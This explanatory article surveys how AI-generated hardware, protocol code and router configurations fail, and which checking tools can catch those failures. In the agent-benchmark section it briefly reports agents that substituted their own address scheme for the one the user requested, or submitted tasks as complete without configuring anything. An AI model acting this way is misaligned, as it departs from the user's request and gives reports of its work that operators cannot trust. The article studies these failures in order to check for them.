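If we pick two of the 23 failures at random, there is a 91% chance that they match, which is close to the pessimistic value of s above. The count leaves out the attempts that passed, so we can't tell how often a vote among the nine models would have chosen the wrong version. The prompt was also a single sentence that didn't mention signed numbers. Asking what the circuit returns for −5 would have exposed the mistake with no need to compare answers.

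### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers hoped to make software reliable through this kind of comparison long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method would be very reliable if the versions failed independently.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, which described when to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

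Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests.

Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in reasoning. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one point between the directions to the other two is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of geometry, not the specification.

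Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and three former students objected. Avizienis argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics' own published experiments had not tested independence. They added that a NASA-led study had also found that failures weren't independent in 20 programs developed by a process much like the one the critics recommended.

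Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a majority gives a wrong answer only if its members make *similar* errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. They were right about a system that has to keep running, but Joseph's point holds for a user who compares designs before using any of them, because two designs that fail differently on the same input will disagree, and the disagreement warns the user.

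In their reply, Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, an improvement of about 17 times. They objected to assuming an even larger improvement, not to voting itself. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the reliability life-critical software needs.

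In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification. They had 23 models write programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. On 429 of a million further tests, at least two of the 48 programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

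The most common fault was again geometric. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, while the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5. Models from different companies made this mistake, in programs written in different languages.

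Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But one bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and any two good ones could outvote it. Voting can't remove a fault that two of the three programs share.

### What does mixing model families add?

Answers from several models can include right ones that a single model never produces, as the Nvidia study of 17 models showed. Using several models also makes shared errors less likely, but they are still fairly common.

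Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether programs written by language models fail independently, using 224 programming problems and 12 models. They compared the benefit of a vote among five programs with the benefit it would have had if failures were independent. Votes that mixed models achieved 44% of that ideal benefit, and votes within one model achieved 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

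For hardware, Alvanaki and colleagues took five designs each from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 Coder. They used equivalence checking to group the designs for each task and counted how many of the four models appeared in the largest group. Their published totals imply these results for the 70 tasks they could score:

| Models in the largest group | Tasks | Largest group right |
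|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 15 (42%) |
| 2 | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| 3 | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| 4 | 19 | 18 (95%) |

Here, a design counts as "right" if it passed the benchmark's tests, which is a weaker standard than a proof. The middle rows contain too few tasks to show that a third model adds anything to a second. The difference between one model and four is clear, although part of it must come from easy tasks, on which models tend to be right and to agree. A user who accepted only four-way agreement would have set aside 51 tasks, including 26 in which the largest group was right.

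Generating all the designs for 78 tasks cost about $15, or 19 cents per task, and comparing them took a median of 16 minutes per task. The comparisons used a commercial equivalence checker, but the laptop experiment with Yosys shows that a free one can handle small circuits. With one design from each model instead of five, the median time fell to one minute. Four-way agreement was still right more than 93% of the time, but it occurred on only 14% of tasks instead of 27%.

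Mixing models helps least when the wording of the specification is likely to mislead all of them. *FCP* (2026) compares separately written formal versions of hardware requirements. In one test, versions that agreed were right nine times and wrong twice. Both errors came from a sentence about an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several requesters goes next. It was meant to describe a fair rotation, in which the last requester served goes to the back of the queue, but both versions interpreted it as always shifting the priority by one position.

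Suppose requester 0 has priority, but only requester 2 makes a request, and it is granted. Priority then passes to requester 3 under the fair rotation, but to requester 1 under the literal reading. In FCP, the misreadings were found because the resulting properties failed on a correct design and a separate step had already flagged the sentence as ambiguous. A user with no correct design to test against would have to rely on that flag or work through an example like this one by hand.

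## How does generated network code go wrong?

A generated network program often works the first time someone tries it because the programmer runs both ends on one computer, where messages rarely disappear or arrive out of order. If the same model wrote both ends, they can also contain the same misreading of the protocol, just as a hardware design and its tests can contain the same mistake. The faults appear later, when the program runs on a real network and has to communicate with software that somebody else wrote.

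Many programs can implement the same protocol. *CornerCase* (2026), a project that tests protocol programs with extreme inputs, covers at least ten servers for DNS, the system that turns names such as example.org into addresses, and at least eight implementations of QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP. A generated QUIC client may have to communicate with any of those QUIC implementations, as well as with broken or hostile programs that send malformed packets. The people who write the programs at the two ends of a connection usually coordinate only through the RFCs and their later amendments.

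### A server that counts the same sale twice

Suppose a shop's till reports each sale to a server. The till sends `OPEN`, and the server replies `READY`. For each sale, the till sends `ADD` with the amount, and the server adds it to a total and replies `OK`. If no reply comes within a second, the till sends the same message again. Every message carries a connection number, and the `ADD` messages are also numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

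A model might write this state machine for the server:

```python
def receive(self, msg):
    if self.state == "IDLE" and msg.kind == "OPEN":
        self.total = 0
        self.state = "OPEN"
        self.send("READY")
    elif self.state == "OPEN" and msg.kind == "ADD":
        self.total += msg.amount
        self.send("OK")
```

The code never uses the numbers, because an exchange works without them when nothing goes wrong. After `OPEN` and one `ADD` of 5, the total is 5 and the till has received both replies.

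Now suppose the network loses one `OK`:

| Event | Server's total |
|---|---|
| `OPEN` arrives, and the server sends `READY` | 0 |
| `ADD` 5 arrives, and the server sends `OK` | 5 |
| The network loses the `OK` | 5 |
| The till's timer expires, and it sends `ADD` 5 again | 5 |
| The second copy arrives, and the server sends `OK` | 10 |

The shop made one sale of 5, but the server has recorded 10. Neither program reports an error.

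Losing `READY` causes a different fault. The till sends `OPEN` again, but the server is already in the `OPEN` state, so neither branch applies. The server doesn't reply, and the till repeats `OPEN` forever.

Accepting `OPEN` in any state would fix this but make the server vulnerable to late messages. Suppose the first `OPEN` is delayed in the network. The till sends another, which arrives promptly, and then reports its sale, bringing the total to 5. When the first `OPEN` arrives, the server resets the total to 0.

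A better server uses the numbers:

```python
def receive(self, msg):
    if msg.kind == "OPEN":
        if msg.conn != self.conn:
            self.conn, self.total, self.last = msg.conn, 0, 0
        self.send("READY")
    elif msg.kind == "ADD" and msg.conn == self.conn:
        if msg.seq == self.last + 1:
            self.total += msg.amount
            self.last = msg.seq
        self.send("OK", self.last)
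```

The server now answers a repeated `OPEN` with another `READY` without changing the total, and a repeated `ADD` with another `OK` without counting it again.

This version still fails if an `OPEN` from an earlier connection arrives late. Its connection number differs from the current one, so the server starts again from 0. TCP guards against this by requiring the client to acknowledge a new number, picked by the server, in the third message of the opening exchange. A client that isn't trying to open a connection won't send that acknowledgment.

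Running the till's protocol over TCP would hide most of these faults, because TCP discards duplicates and puts data back in order. But if the TCP connection breaks before an `OK` arrives, the till still has no record of whether the server counted its last sale.

### Cases that the specification leaves open

A programmer can handle every case in a specification and still get one wrong because the wording is ambiguous. *RFCLLM* (Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) gives an example from the Stream Control Transmission Protocol (SCTP), a relative of TCP. Each side of an SCTP connection chooses a number, called a tag, that the other side must put in its packets, which makes the packets hard for an outsider to forge. If a request to open a connection arrives at an unexpected moment, RFC 9260 requires a reply with "the same parameters" as the receiving endpoint's original request. The phrase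 leaves unclear which side's tag belongs in the reply's header. A reasonable reader could choose the wrong one, and an attacker could then inject forged packets and take over the connection.

Even specialists sometimes cite an outdated RFC. In their list of protocols, Chen and colleagues cite RFC 4960, from 2007, for SCTP, although RFC 9260 replaced it in 2022.

In other cases the specification has no rule at all. The standards for 5G mobile networks define message formats formally but describe in prose what to do with each message, so a valid message can arrive in a state that no rule covers. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guides a language model through the states. The system reported 197 gaps and ambiguities in 36 procedures, and experts accepted 185 of them. Dang and colleagues then sent the same inputs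 to two established 5G programs, and 60 of the findings led to visible differences in behaviour.

Two programs can both comply with a standard and still be incompatible. Someone who tests a generated program against only one other program may unknowingly tailor it to that program's implementation choices, and it may then fail to connect to others.

A language model that implements only the official state diagram in an RFC will also leave out details that appear only in the prose. *RFSeek and Ye Shall Find* (2025) presents a system that draws state diagrams from the text of RFCs. The system recovered nearly all the states and transitions in the official diagrams, and consistently found further details that those diagrams omit.

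### Does a model read the RFC or remember it?

Chen and colleagues tested how well eight models understand the state machines of 16 protocols, including TCP, SCTP, the email protocols SMTP and IMAP, and BGP, which networks use to exchange routes. The models ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They answered 1,482 questions of four kinds:

- Given a state and an event, what is the next state, and what actions does the endpoint take?
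- What could cause a move from one given state to another?
- Given an event and the state it led to, what was the previous state?
- What are all the possible paths between two states?

One researcher built a reference state machine for each protocol by hand from diagrams, tables and prose in the RFCs, from earlier research, and from an existing dataset whose errors they corrected. For the first three kinds of question, two automatic graders compared each answer with the reference. One measured how similar the wording was, and the other, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether the meaning was the same. The wording grader made some bad mistakes, such as accepting "Disconnected" for "Connected". Two language models graded the paths. On a sample of 50 verdicts, the researchers agreed with the language-model grading 98% of the time.

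Each model answered under four conditions: from memory, with RFC passages selected by ChatGPT, with passages selected by a person, and with the complete table of transitions. The table below shows the percentage scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best overall average.

| Question | Memory | Passages chosen by ChatGPT | Passages chosen by a person | Transition table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
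| Next state and actions | 48 | 49 | 59 | 95 |
| Cause of a transition | 24 | 22 | 28 | 92 |
| Previous state | 39 | 40 | 52 | 83 |
| All paths | 19 | 23 | 26 | 79 |

The passages that ChatGPT selected made almost no difference. Passages selected by a person helped more, and the transition table helped most. The model followed a state machine fairly well when given one, but had much more trouble finding the rules in prose. A user who attaches an RFC to a request therefore can't assume that the model will use it to correct its mistakes about the protocol.

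The gap between models given prose and models given the table is probably smaller than these scores suggest. A model with the table could copy the wording of the reference answers, while a model with the RFC had to find wording that the graders would accept. This matters most for causes, which are free text. The researchers also limited answers to 1,000 tokens. In PPP, a protocol for direct links, two states have about 33 paths between them on average, so a complete answer often couldn't have fit.

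Averaged over all four conditions, Claude named the right next state 87% of the time but the right actions, such as resetting a retransmission timer, only 51% of the time. A program that moves to the right state but doesn't reset the timer will work until the network loses a packet.

Scores also varied a lot between protocols. The average across all models and questions was 59% for IMAP and 57% for TCP, but 25% for RTSP, which controls streaming media. The RFCs for IMAP and TCP contain state diagrams. RTSP has only three states, but its RFC lists 33 transitions in tables.

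None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and none wrote or ran any code. An agent that can test its program against another implementation might correct many of these misunderstandings, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

### Router configurations

Researchers have studied generated router configurations more thoroughly than generated protocol programs. An early study, *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (Mondal, Tang and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4 produced promising drafts with serious errors.

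In one task, GPT-4 translated a Cisco configuration into the format of another manufacturer, Juniper. One rule in the original covered a block of 256 addresses and every smaller block inside it. GPT-4 often left out the smaller blocks, so the translated rule covered different routes.

In another task, a customer's network connected to several internet providers that weren't supposed to reach each other through it. The central router had to label each incoming route with the provider it came from. Before advertising routes to one provider, it had to remove those that carried any other provider's label. GPT-4 added the right labels but put all the removal conditions into a single rule. Mondal and colleagues explain that this rule removes only routes that carry *all* the other labels. A route from one provider normally carries just one label, so the router would still advertise it to the other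 providers.

A checking tool found a route that exposed this mistake, but GPT-4 couldn't fix it from the example. A person had to tell it to put each condition in a separate rule. GPT-4 eventually produced configurations that passed the checks for both tasks. Each task took two correction messages from a person, plus about 20 automatic ones for the translation and 12 for the provider task.

Models have improved since then. In *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, Politis (2026) gave three free chatbots a diagram of two connected networks, each with three routers, and asked for all six configurations in one message. GPT-5.3 got everything right.

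Inside each network, the routers shared routes using a protocol called OSPF, and the two border routers exchanged routes using BGP. Each border router therefore had to copy routes in both directions between the two protocols, but Gemini 3 Flash's configuration copied them only from OSPF into BGP. Both border routers had every route they needed, while the four inner routers had only two of their six. Someone who checked only the border routers would have thought the networks were properly connected. The third chatbot, running Mistral Medium 3, left every router with one route out of six.

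The test used one small network and one attempt per chatbot, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.3 gets configurations right. Politis counted only missing routes and assumed there were no unwanted ones, so GPT-4's faulty provider rule could have scored 100% by that measure.

### Agents that operate networks

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 480 tasks on small emulated networks running real router software. An agent had 20 turns to read configurations, enter commands and run diagnostics. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved.

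The best agent used DeepSeek V4 Pro and passed all the tests on 85.2% of tasks. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, did so on 4.6% of tasks in the same mode. Liu, Xie and colleagues tested only models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek V4 families, so the strongest agents of late 2026 may do better.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports that it had finished were also fairly reliable. It declared 76.4% of the tasks complete, and about 96% of those passed. In most of the other passing runs, it was still working when it ran out of turns. Only about half of the networks that Qwen3-32B declared complete passed, even in its better mode. The reliability of an agent's claim that its network works therefore depends heavily on the model.

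More reasoning didn't always help. When DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned at length before acting, its pass rate fell to 73.8%. In some runs it issued several commands at once, got an error because the system allowed only one per turn, and then submitted the task without configuring anything.

Some failures left a network that looked sensible. In one task, an agent replaced the addresses the user had asked for with its own scheme, which was internally consistent. A beginner could catch this by comparing the addresses in the configuration with those in the request.

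The benchmark tests for unwanted behaviour only if the task explicitly forbids it, so a configuration could pass and still have side effects. Liu, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it could, for example, leak routes to a network that shouldn't have them.

Repairing a large network is much harder. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 231 faulty networks of 20 to 754 devices, with an average of about 16,000 lines of configuration. The 27 types of fault include the omission Gemini made in Politis's experiment. Each model received a list of symptoms, such as one router failing to reach another, and had to propose all its changes at once.

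| Model | Fully repaired | Average repair score | New faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 57.8% | 8.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.3% | 44.2% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 55.4% | 11.3% |

A network counted as fully repaired only if the changes fixed every symptom and broke nothing else. The last two columns are shares of all violated requirements, including those the repair caused. GPT-5.2 repaired the most overall, but Claude did less new damage. When a network had several faults, models often found some of them and stopped.

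On average, the faults changed less than half a per cent of the configuration's lines but about 7% of the network's required behaviour, so a reviewer can't judge how risky a proposed change is by its length.

The 25.5% and 85.2% figures come from different tasks. The repair benchmark used much larger networks, most of them with more than one fault. Its models also couldn't test their changes, whereas the agents in *NetConfArena* could, and the strongest ones spent more than half of their actions on testing.

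### Few measurements of protocol programs

There is much less evidence on complete protocol implementations than on hardware. There seems to be no counterpart to VerilogEval or DVBench that measures how often current agents correctly implement TCP, QUIC, DNS or BGP. Most of the evidence comes from individual projects, and people are more likely to publish the ones that worked.

According to *RFSeek and Ye Shall Find*, an earlier system called SAGE generated working implementations of ICMP, the simple protocol behind the `ping` command, that could communicate with other programs. *LLMs Unleashed* presents a system that uses language models to generate code for ICMP, TCP and two other protocols from their RFCs. ICMP has little of the connection state that makes TCP difficult, so success with ICMP is weak evidence that a system can generate TCP correctly.

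Developers have also published larger programs. In *QUIC + HTTP/3 + WebTransport in Swift*, a developer announced a library that Claude Opus 4.6 had mostly written. The developer described its HTTP/3 code as "RFC compliant" but had tested it only on Linux and couldn't vouch for its reliability. In *Building a 100% LLM-written, standards-compliant HTTP 2.0 server from scratch*, the blogger outervationai describes having Gemini 2.5 Pro revise each part of a web server until it compiled, its unit tests passed and a separate model call judged the change complete. Code that violates the standard can still pass all of these checks if the code, the tests and the model's review are based on the same misreading.

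Slides from Netdev, a Linux networking conference, present a case study of AI-generated code proposed for the Linux kernel. The 5,155 lines added features for a protocol that lets a packet carry a list of points to pass through. Over the following month, expert reviewers raised about 40 problems, even though they covered only five of the seven patches. One patch implemented neither of two relevant sections of RFC 9433. The code also treated a packet with a damaged routing header as if it had no such header, so an attacker could bypass the authentication check.

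According to the slides, the failures to follow the specification were fatal, and the project's automatic tests could not detect them. The kernel developers merged none of the code and agreed on a complete rework. Netdev's slides put the effort of reviewing the code at five to ten times that of generating it.

### Cloudflare's Matrix server

The best-known public case involves Matrix, a chat system in which many independent servers share the same rooms. *Building a serverless, post-quantum Matrix homeserver*, a post by Kuntz on Cloudflare's blog in January 2026, described a Matrix server that runs on the company's cloud platform. The Stack, a technology news site, called the server "vibe-coded", meaning a language model had written much of it. The project's public page initially described it as "production-grade".

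Matrix developers who read the code found that essential parts of the protocol were missing. Matthew Hodgson, one of Matrix's founders, pointed out that the server didn't check users' permissions or store a room's history in the form the protocol requires (InfoQ, 2026). The code that should have checked authorisation contained a comment with a reminder to add the check.

It also lacked state resolution, the procedure servers use to settle conflicting changes. Suppose an administrator on one server bans a user while that user renames the room from another server. The two changes may reach different servers in different orders, so every server has to apply the same rules to decide whether the new name counts. Otherwise, they will end up with different versions of the room. If one server hosts a few friendly users, such a conflict may never arise, so a demonstration can work without state resolution.

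Cloudflare amended the post to call the server a proof of concept and a personal project. Kuntz still writes in the amended version that the project includes event authorisation and state resolution, which contradicts what the Matrix developers found in the code.

A programmer who knew nothing about Matrix could have noticed some warning signs. Searching the code for "TODO" would have shown that the authorisation check was missing. The post names Synapse as the starting point but later describes porting a different server, Tuwunel. It also describes the new code as TypeScript, but some of its examples are in Rust. However, only a reader who knew that Matrix needs state resolution would have noticed that it was missing.

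## What can checking tools establish about network code?

A test that made two conflicting changes to a room would have exposed the missing state resolution in Cloudflare's Matrix server. But whoever writes that test has to know that such conflicts happen. Every tool for checking network code similarly depends on what its user supplies.

| Check | What it needs | What it can find | What it misses |
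|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance suite | Tests written from the standard | Broken rules that a test covers | Rules without a test, or with no effect visible from outside |
| Interoperability run | One other implementation | Two programs that can't communicate | Messages the other program never sends |
| Differential testing | Several implementations | Inputs on which they disagree | Errors they all share |
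| Fuzzing | The running program | Crashes and hangs | Wrong answers |
| Configuration analysis | Configuration files and a question | Routes or packets that break the stated rule | Rules nobody asked about |
| Model checking | A formal model of the protocol | Orders of events that break a stated property | Faults in the code |
| Proof of an implementation | A formal specification and code suited to proof | Any departure from the specification | Errors in the specification |

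The first four are tests. The last three can cover every case, but only for the question, model or specification that somebody wrote down.

### Conformance tests and interoperability runs

A conformance suite sends messages to a program and compares its replies with what the standard requires. For example, RFC 5321, the standard for sending email, forbids a client from starting a second message before it has finished or cancelled the first. A test can send `MAIL FROM`, name a recipient, and then send `MAIL FROM` again. Most servers refuse the second `MAIL FROM` or close the connection, but the mail server Mailpit replied "Ok" until *CornerCase* exposed the fault and Mailpit's developers fixed it.

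A conformance test takes its expected reply from the RFC, so it can catch a fault that every existing program shares. But many rules are hard to test from outside the program. McMillan and Zuck (2019), in *Formal specification and testing of QUIC*, found that a large part of the draft QUIC standard, perhaps most of it, was not usefully testable. Some rules concern events inside the program. Others require something to happen eventually, and a tester who sees no reply can't tell whether the program failed to send it or the network lost it.

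An interoperability run connects the program to another implementation of the same protocol and checks that the two can exchange data. It is a good first check of a generated client because the other program's developers interpreted the standard independently. The user doesn't need to know the protocol well to do the run. However, how much the run tests depends on what the other program happens to send, as the research company Galois points out in *QUIC Testing, a Quick Replication*.

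A server using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, has to respond properly when a client asks for a version the server doesn't know. No existing client asked for future versions, so developers often left this case untested, and many servers got it wrong. Browsers worked around the faulty servers by retrying with older versions, and attackers used this workaround to force connections onto weaker encryption.

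### Differential testing

Differential testing means giving several implementations the same inputs and investigating every disagreement, much like the comparison of generated circuits described earlier. It suits network code because popular protocols already have many implementations.

Tests find a fault only if their inputs trigger it. In *CornerCase*, GPT-5 reads an RFC one section at a time, copies out each sentence that restricts what a program may send, and writes tests just inside and just outside each limit. For example, each part of a DNS name can have up to 63 bytes, so the tests include names with parts of 63 and 64 bytes. This method worked much better than asking for tests in a single request. For the email standard, it found 526 disagreements, compared with 124 when GPT-5 wrote tests section by section without first listing the rules.

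The project ran its tests on 38 implementations of five protocols:

| Protocol | Tests | Tests with a disagreement | Left after automatic sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMTP (email) | 630 | 526 | 54 |
| HTTP | 757 | 297 | 42 |
| DNS | 213 | 156 | 23 |
| BGP (one extension) | 98 | 64 | 20 |
| QUIC | 328 | 16 | 5 |

More than half of the 2,026 tests produced a disagreement. GPT-5 scored each disagreement on how likely it was to be a real fault, and the software grouped those that tested the same rule. That left 144 for people to inspect, and from these they reported 42 bugs. When the paper appeared, developers had acknowledged 26 of the bugs and fixed 18. The sorting may have discarded some real faults, and the paper doesn't give a count of them.

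As with generated circuits, a disagreement between two programs doesn't show which one is wrong. In one BGP test, the router program GoBGP accepted a route that had already passed through its own group of networks, which can make traffic go in circles. Another program, FRR, correctly rejected it. In a related test, however, FRR rejected valid routes, so neither program can serve as a golden design for the other.

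Sometimes two programs behave differently and neither is wrong. Dang and colleagues, whose search for gaps in the 5G standards appears in the last section, sent two 5G programs a valid command to release a phone's data sessions, in which one session number was out of date. One program released a single session, while the other disconnected the phone completely. The standard doesn't specify what to do in this case.

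Agreement between servers can be misleading too. *CornerCase* reports that three DNS servers, BIND, NSD and Twisted, all sent incomplete answers without marking them as cut short. A user who compared only those three would have seen no disagreement.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of random or altered messages and watches for crashes. It needs no specification and is good at finding parsers that read past the end of a packet. But it usually can't detect a wrong answer, so it would miss the shop server from the last section counting a sale twice. *AICCE* (2026), which describes a compliance checker, also says that fuzzing exposes fragile code but doesn't measure how well a program follows a standard.

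Encryption also makes fuzzing harder. A server rejects an encrypted message if even one byte has changed, so random changes mostly test the code that rejects messages. *SeriCrypt* (2026) uses a language model to extract the message structure from the specification and ordinary software to compute the keys and check values. The resulting messages completed the opening exchange in all 10 test configurations, which lets a fuzzer reach the code that runs after it. When the researchers just asked the language model to write the client, the client didn't complete any exchanges.

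### A route filter that leaks private addresses

Networks use certain blocks of addresses internally and shouldn't advertise them to the internet. One of these blocks is 10.0.0.0/8, which contains every address that starts with 10. The number after the slash is how many leading bits are fixed, so 10.1.0.0/16 is a smaller block inside 10.0.0.0/8.

Suppose somebody asks a model for a Cisco configuration that never advertises private addresses to the internet provider, and gets this:

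```
ip prefix-list PRIVATE permit 10.0.0.0/8
ip prefix-list PRIVATE permit 172.16.0.0/12
ip prefix-list PRIVATE permit 192.168.0.0/16

route-map TO_PROVIDER deny 10
 match ip address prefix-list PRIVATE
route-map TO_PROVIDER permit 20
```

The first three lines put the private blocks on a list. The first `route-map` rule rejects routes on the list, and the second admits everything else. The blocks are the right ones, and the router loads the file without an error.

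The filter is faulty because each line of the list matches only a route for exactly the block it names. A company with an office on 10.1.0.0/16 will advertise that smaller block, which isn't on the list, so the filter lets it through.

Batfish is a tool that reads configuration files and works out what the routers would do, without touching the network. According to Batfish's *Analyzing BGP Route Policies*, its query `testRoutePolicies` shows what a filter does with one given route. If the user tries 10.0.0.0/8, Batfish reports that the filter rejects it, so the filter seems to work. The query `searchRoutePolicies` instead looks for any route that breaks the user's rule:

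```python
bf.q.searchRoutePolicies(
    nodes="border1",
    policies="TO_PROVIDER",
    inputConstraints=BgpRouteConstraints(prefix=["10.0.0.0/8:8-32"]),
    action="permit")
```

This query checks whether the filter on the router `border1` permits any route inside 10.0.0.0/8 with between 8 and 32 fixed bits. Batfish would return an example, such as 10.0.0.0/9. The user can fix the filter by adding `le 32` to each line of the list, so that the line also matches smaller blocks. The same query then finds no such route, and this result covers all 33.5 million blocks in the range.

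The query works only because its author wrote `:8-32`. Someone who believes that 10.0.0.0/8 automatically includes the smaller blocks, which is the mistake behind the filter, may leave this out. The query then covers only the exact block, which the filter does reject, so Batfish finds no problem.

The query also doesn't detect other leaks. GPT-4's faulty filter in the last section passed routes from one provider to another. Finding that fault requires a different query, which a user who has never heard of such leaks won't think to run.

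A language model can also write the query. In *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025), a model writes a routing rule, and Batfish checks it against a formal specification. Both the rule and the specification come from the user's request, so they can contain the same misreading of it.

Even a correct rule can be in the wrong place, like the blocking rule in the first section that never took effect. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, names overlapping rules and conflicting priorities as the most common sources of ambiguity in operators' requests. One rule has to come first in the configuration, but operators often don't specify which.

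Batfish's answers depend on how accurately it models the routers. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, by Brown, Fogel and colleagues, lists fidelity to real networks as one of the main challenges the developers faced. A manufacturer's own tools can also mislead. Juniper's *Understanding Routing Policy Tests* warns that the company's test command may show a BGP filter accepting routes from other protocols, even though the filter wouldn't advertise them in practice.

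### Checking a protocol's design

A protocol can be faulty before anyone writes code for it. To look for such faults, an engineer writes a small formal model of the endpoints' states, the messages they exchange, and what the network may do to those messages. A model checker then explores every order of events the model allows and reports any that breaks a stated property. If the model lets the network lose messages, the checker includes cases where each one is lost.

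*It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes several successes, including one with SIP, which sets up internet phone calls. A SIP document had recorded seven cases in which messages cross in transit and cause confusion. A formal model revealed the same seven and 42 more. Many SIP documents use diagrams that show each message arriving instantly, so the diagrams can't show messages crossing.

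Another case is Chord, a protocol that keeps a ring of computers connected when some of them fail. Its designers advertised "provable correctness", and their paper later won an award for its lasting influence. But when a researcher checked a simple model of Chord with an automatic tool, none of the seven properties that were supposed to hold at all times did. A program that followed the original paper exactly would have had the same faults. Researchers later fixed the protocol and proved the new version correct.

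This kind of analysis takes expertise. The researchers who modelled how 5G phones and networks agree on keys spent several person-months just understanding the standard. They found a flaw that could have led to one customer being charged for another's usage. Basin and colleagues note that the people who did the analyses in their examples had either built the tools or had long experience with them.

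### Testing real QUIC servers against a formal specification

A proof about a formal model of network code doesn't cover the program that people run. A programmer can misread the model or leave part of it out, and the code can have memory faults that the model doesn't represent. Testing the real program against the formal specification can catch some of these errors.

McMillan and Zuck did this for QUIC. They wrote a specification that works as a monitor, checking each packet against a set of rules. For example, no endpoint may use the same packet number twice, so the monitor records the numbers each endpoint has used and reports an error if one is repeated. The tester uses the same rules to generate tests. It acts as the client and sends random packets that the rules allow, including some that no existing client would send.

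The researchers chose four implementations that had done best in interoperability tests, soon dropped one, and found 27 errors. Twelve crashed the server, 13 broke a rule, and two stopped the server from making progress. Of the 23 errors whose cause they knew, 18 needed a sequence of messages that would occur only in unusual or hostile conditions. This is strong evidence that a program can communicate well with others and still have serious faults.

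In the most alarming case, a server resent part of a web page and added unrelated contents of its own memory, which could have included secrets. The monitor caught this because the resent bytes didn't match the originals. The fault appeared about once every 20,000 events, or every 40 minutes of testing.

Another test revealed a weakness in the QUIC standard. When a client's address changes, a QUIC server has to check that the client controls the new address. One server waited for a timer before sending this check, and every change of address restarted the timer. When the tester kept switching between two addresses, the server stopped sending anything. An attacker could cause the same failure by copying a client's packets and resending them from elsewhere, so a later version of the standard added protections.

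The specification left out time limits, responses to invalid messages, and anything that only has to happen eventually. For example, it allowed a server to resend lost data but didn't require it, so a server that never did would have broken no rules, although the researchers might have noticed that it transferred unusually little data. *Network Simulator-centric Compositional Testing* (2025) extends the method to properties that depend on time. *Verifying QUIC implementations using Ivy* (2025) applies it to a later draft of QUIC and again exposed contradictions and ambiguities in the specification.

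### Parsers that come with a proof

A proof can cover the running program if somebody writes the program with the proof in mind. Basin and colleagues describe a proven 2013 implementation of TLS 1.2. Its developers had to choose which of the protocol's many options to support, and the proof didn't cover secrets that leak through the time a computation takes.

Packet parsers are much smaller, so a tool can generate the code and the proof together. EverParse, from Microsoft Research and its collaborators, does this from a format description in a language called 3D. The following description, from Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *3DGen*, covers part of a TCP option that states the largest piece of data an endpoint will accept:

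```c
typedef struct _MAX_SEG_SIZE {
  UINT8    Length;
  UINT16BE MaxSegSize;
} MAX_SEG_SIZE;
```

EverParse turns the description into a parser in C. It proves that the parser is memory-safe, so it never reads past the end of a packet, and that it accepts exactly the messages the description allows. In ordinary parsers, bugs of this kind can go unnoticed for a long time. Linux's TCP code, for example, contained an out-of-bounds read for nearly 20 years before it was fixed in 2019.

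Such a proof doesn't show that the description matches the RFC. `BE` stands for "big-endian", meaning the more significant byte comes first. If the author writes `UINT16` instead, EverParse will generate a parser that provably reads the two bytes in the wrong order, so a size of 1,460 would come out as 46,085. The short example above also accepts any value for `Length`, although RFC 793 gives this option a length of 4.

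In 3DGen, introduced in the first section, GPT-4 writes these descriptions. The system tests each one on sample packets that the packet analyser Wireshark has labelled valid or invalid. With five attempts per protocol, 3DGen produced a description that agreed with Wireshark for nine of 20 protocols. For the other 11, the researchers concluded that Wireshark was accepting packets that the RFC forbids. Two of the researchers corrected the labels by hand, and 3DGen then had at least one passing description for every protocol.

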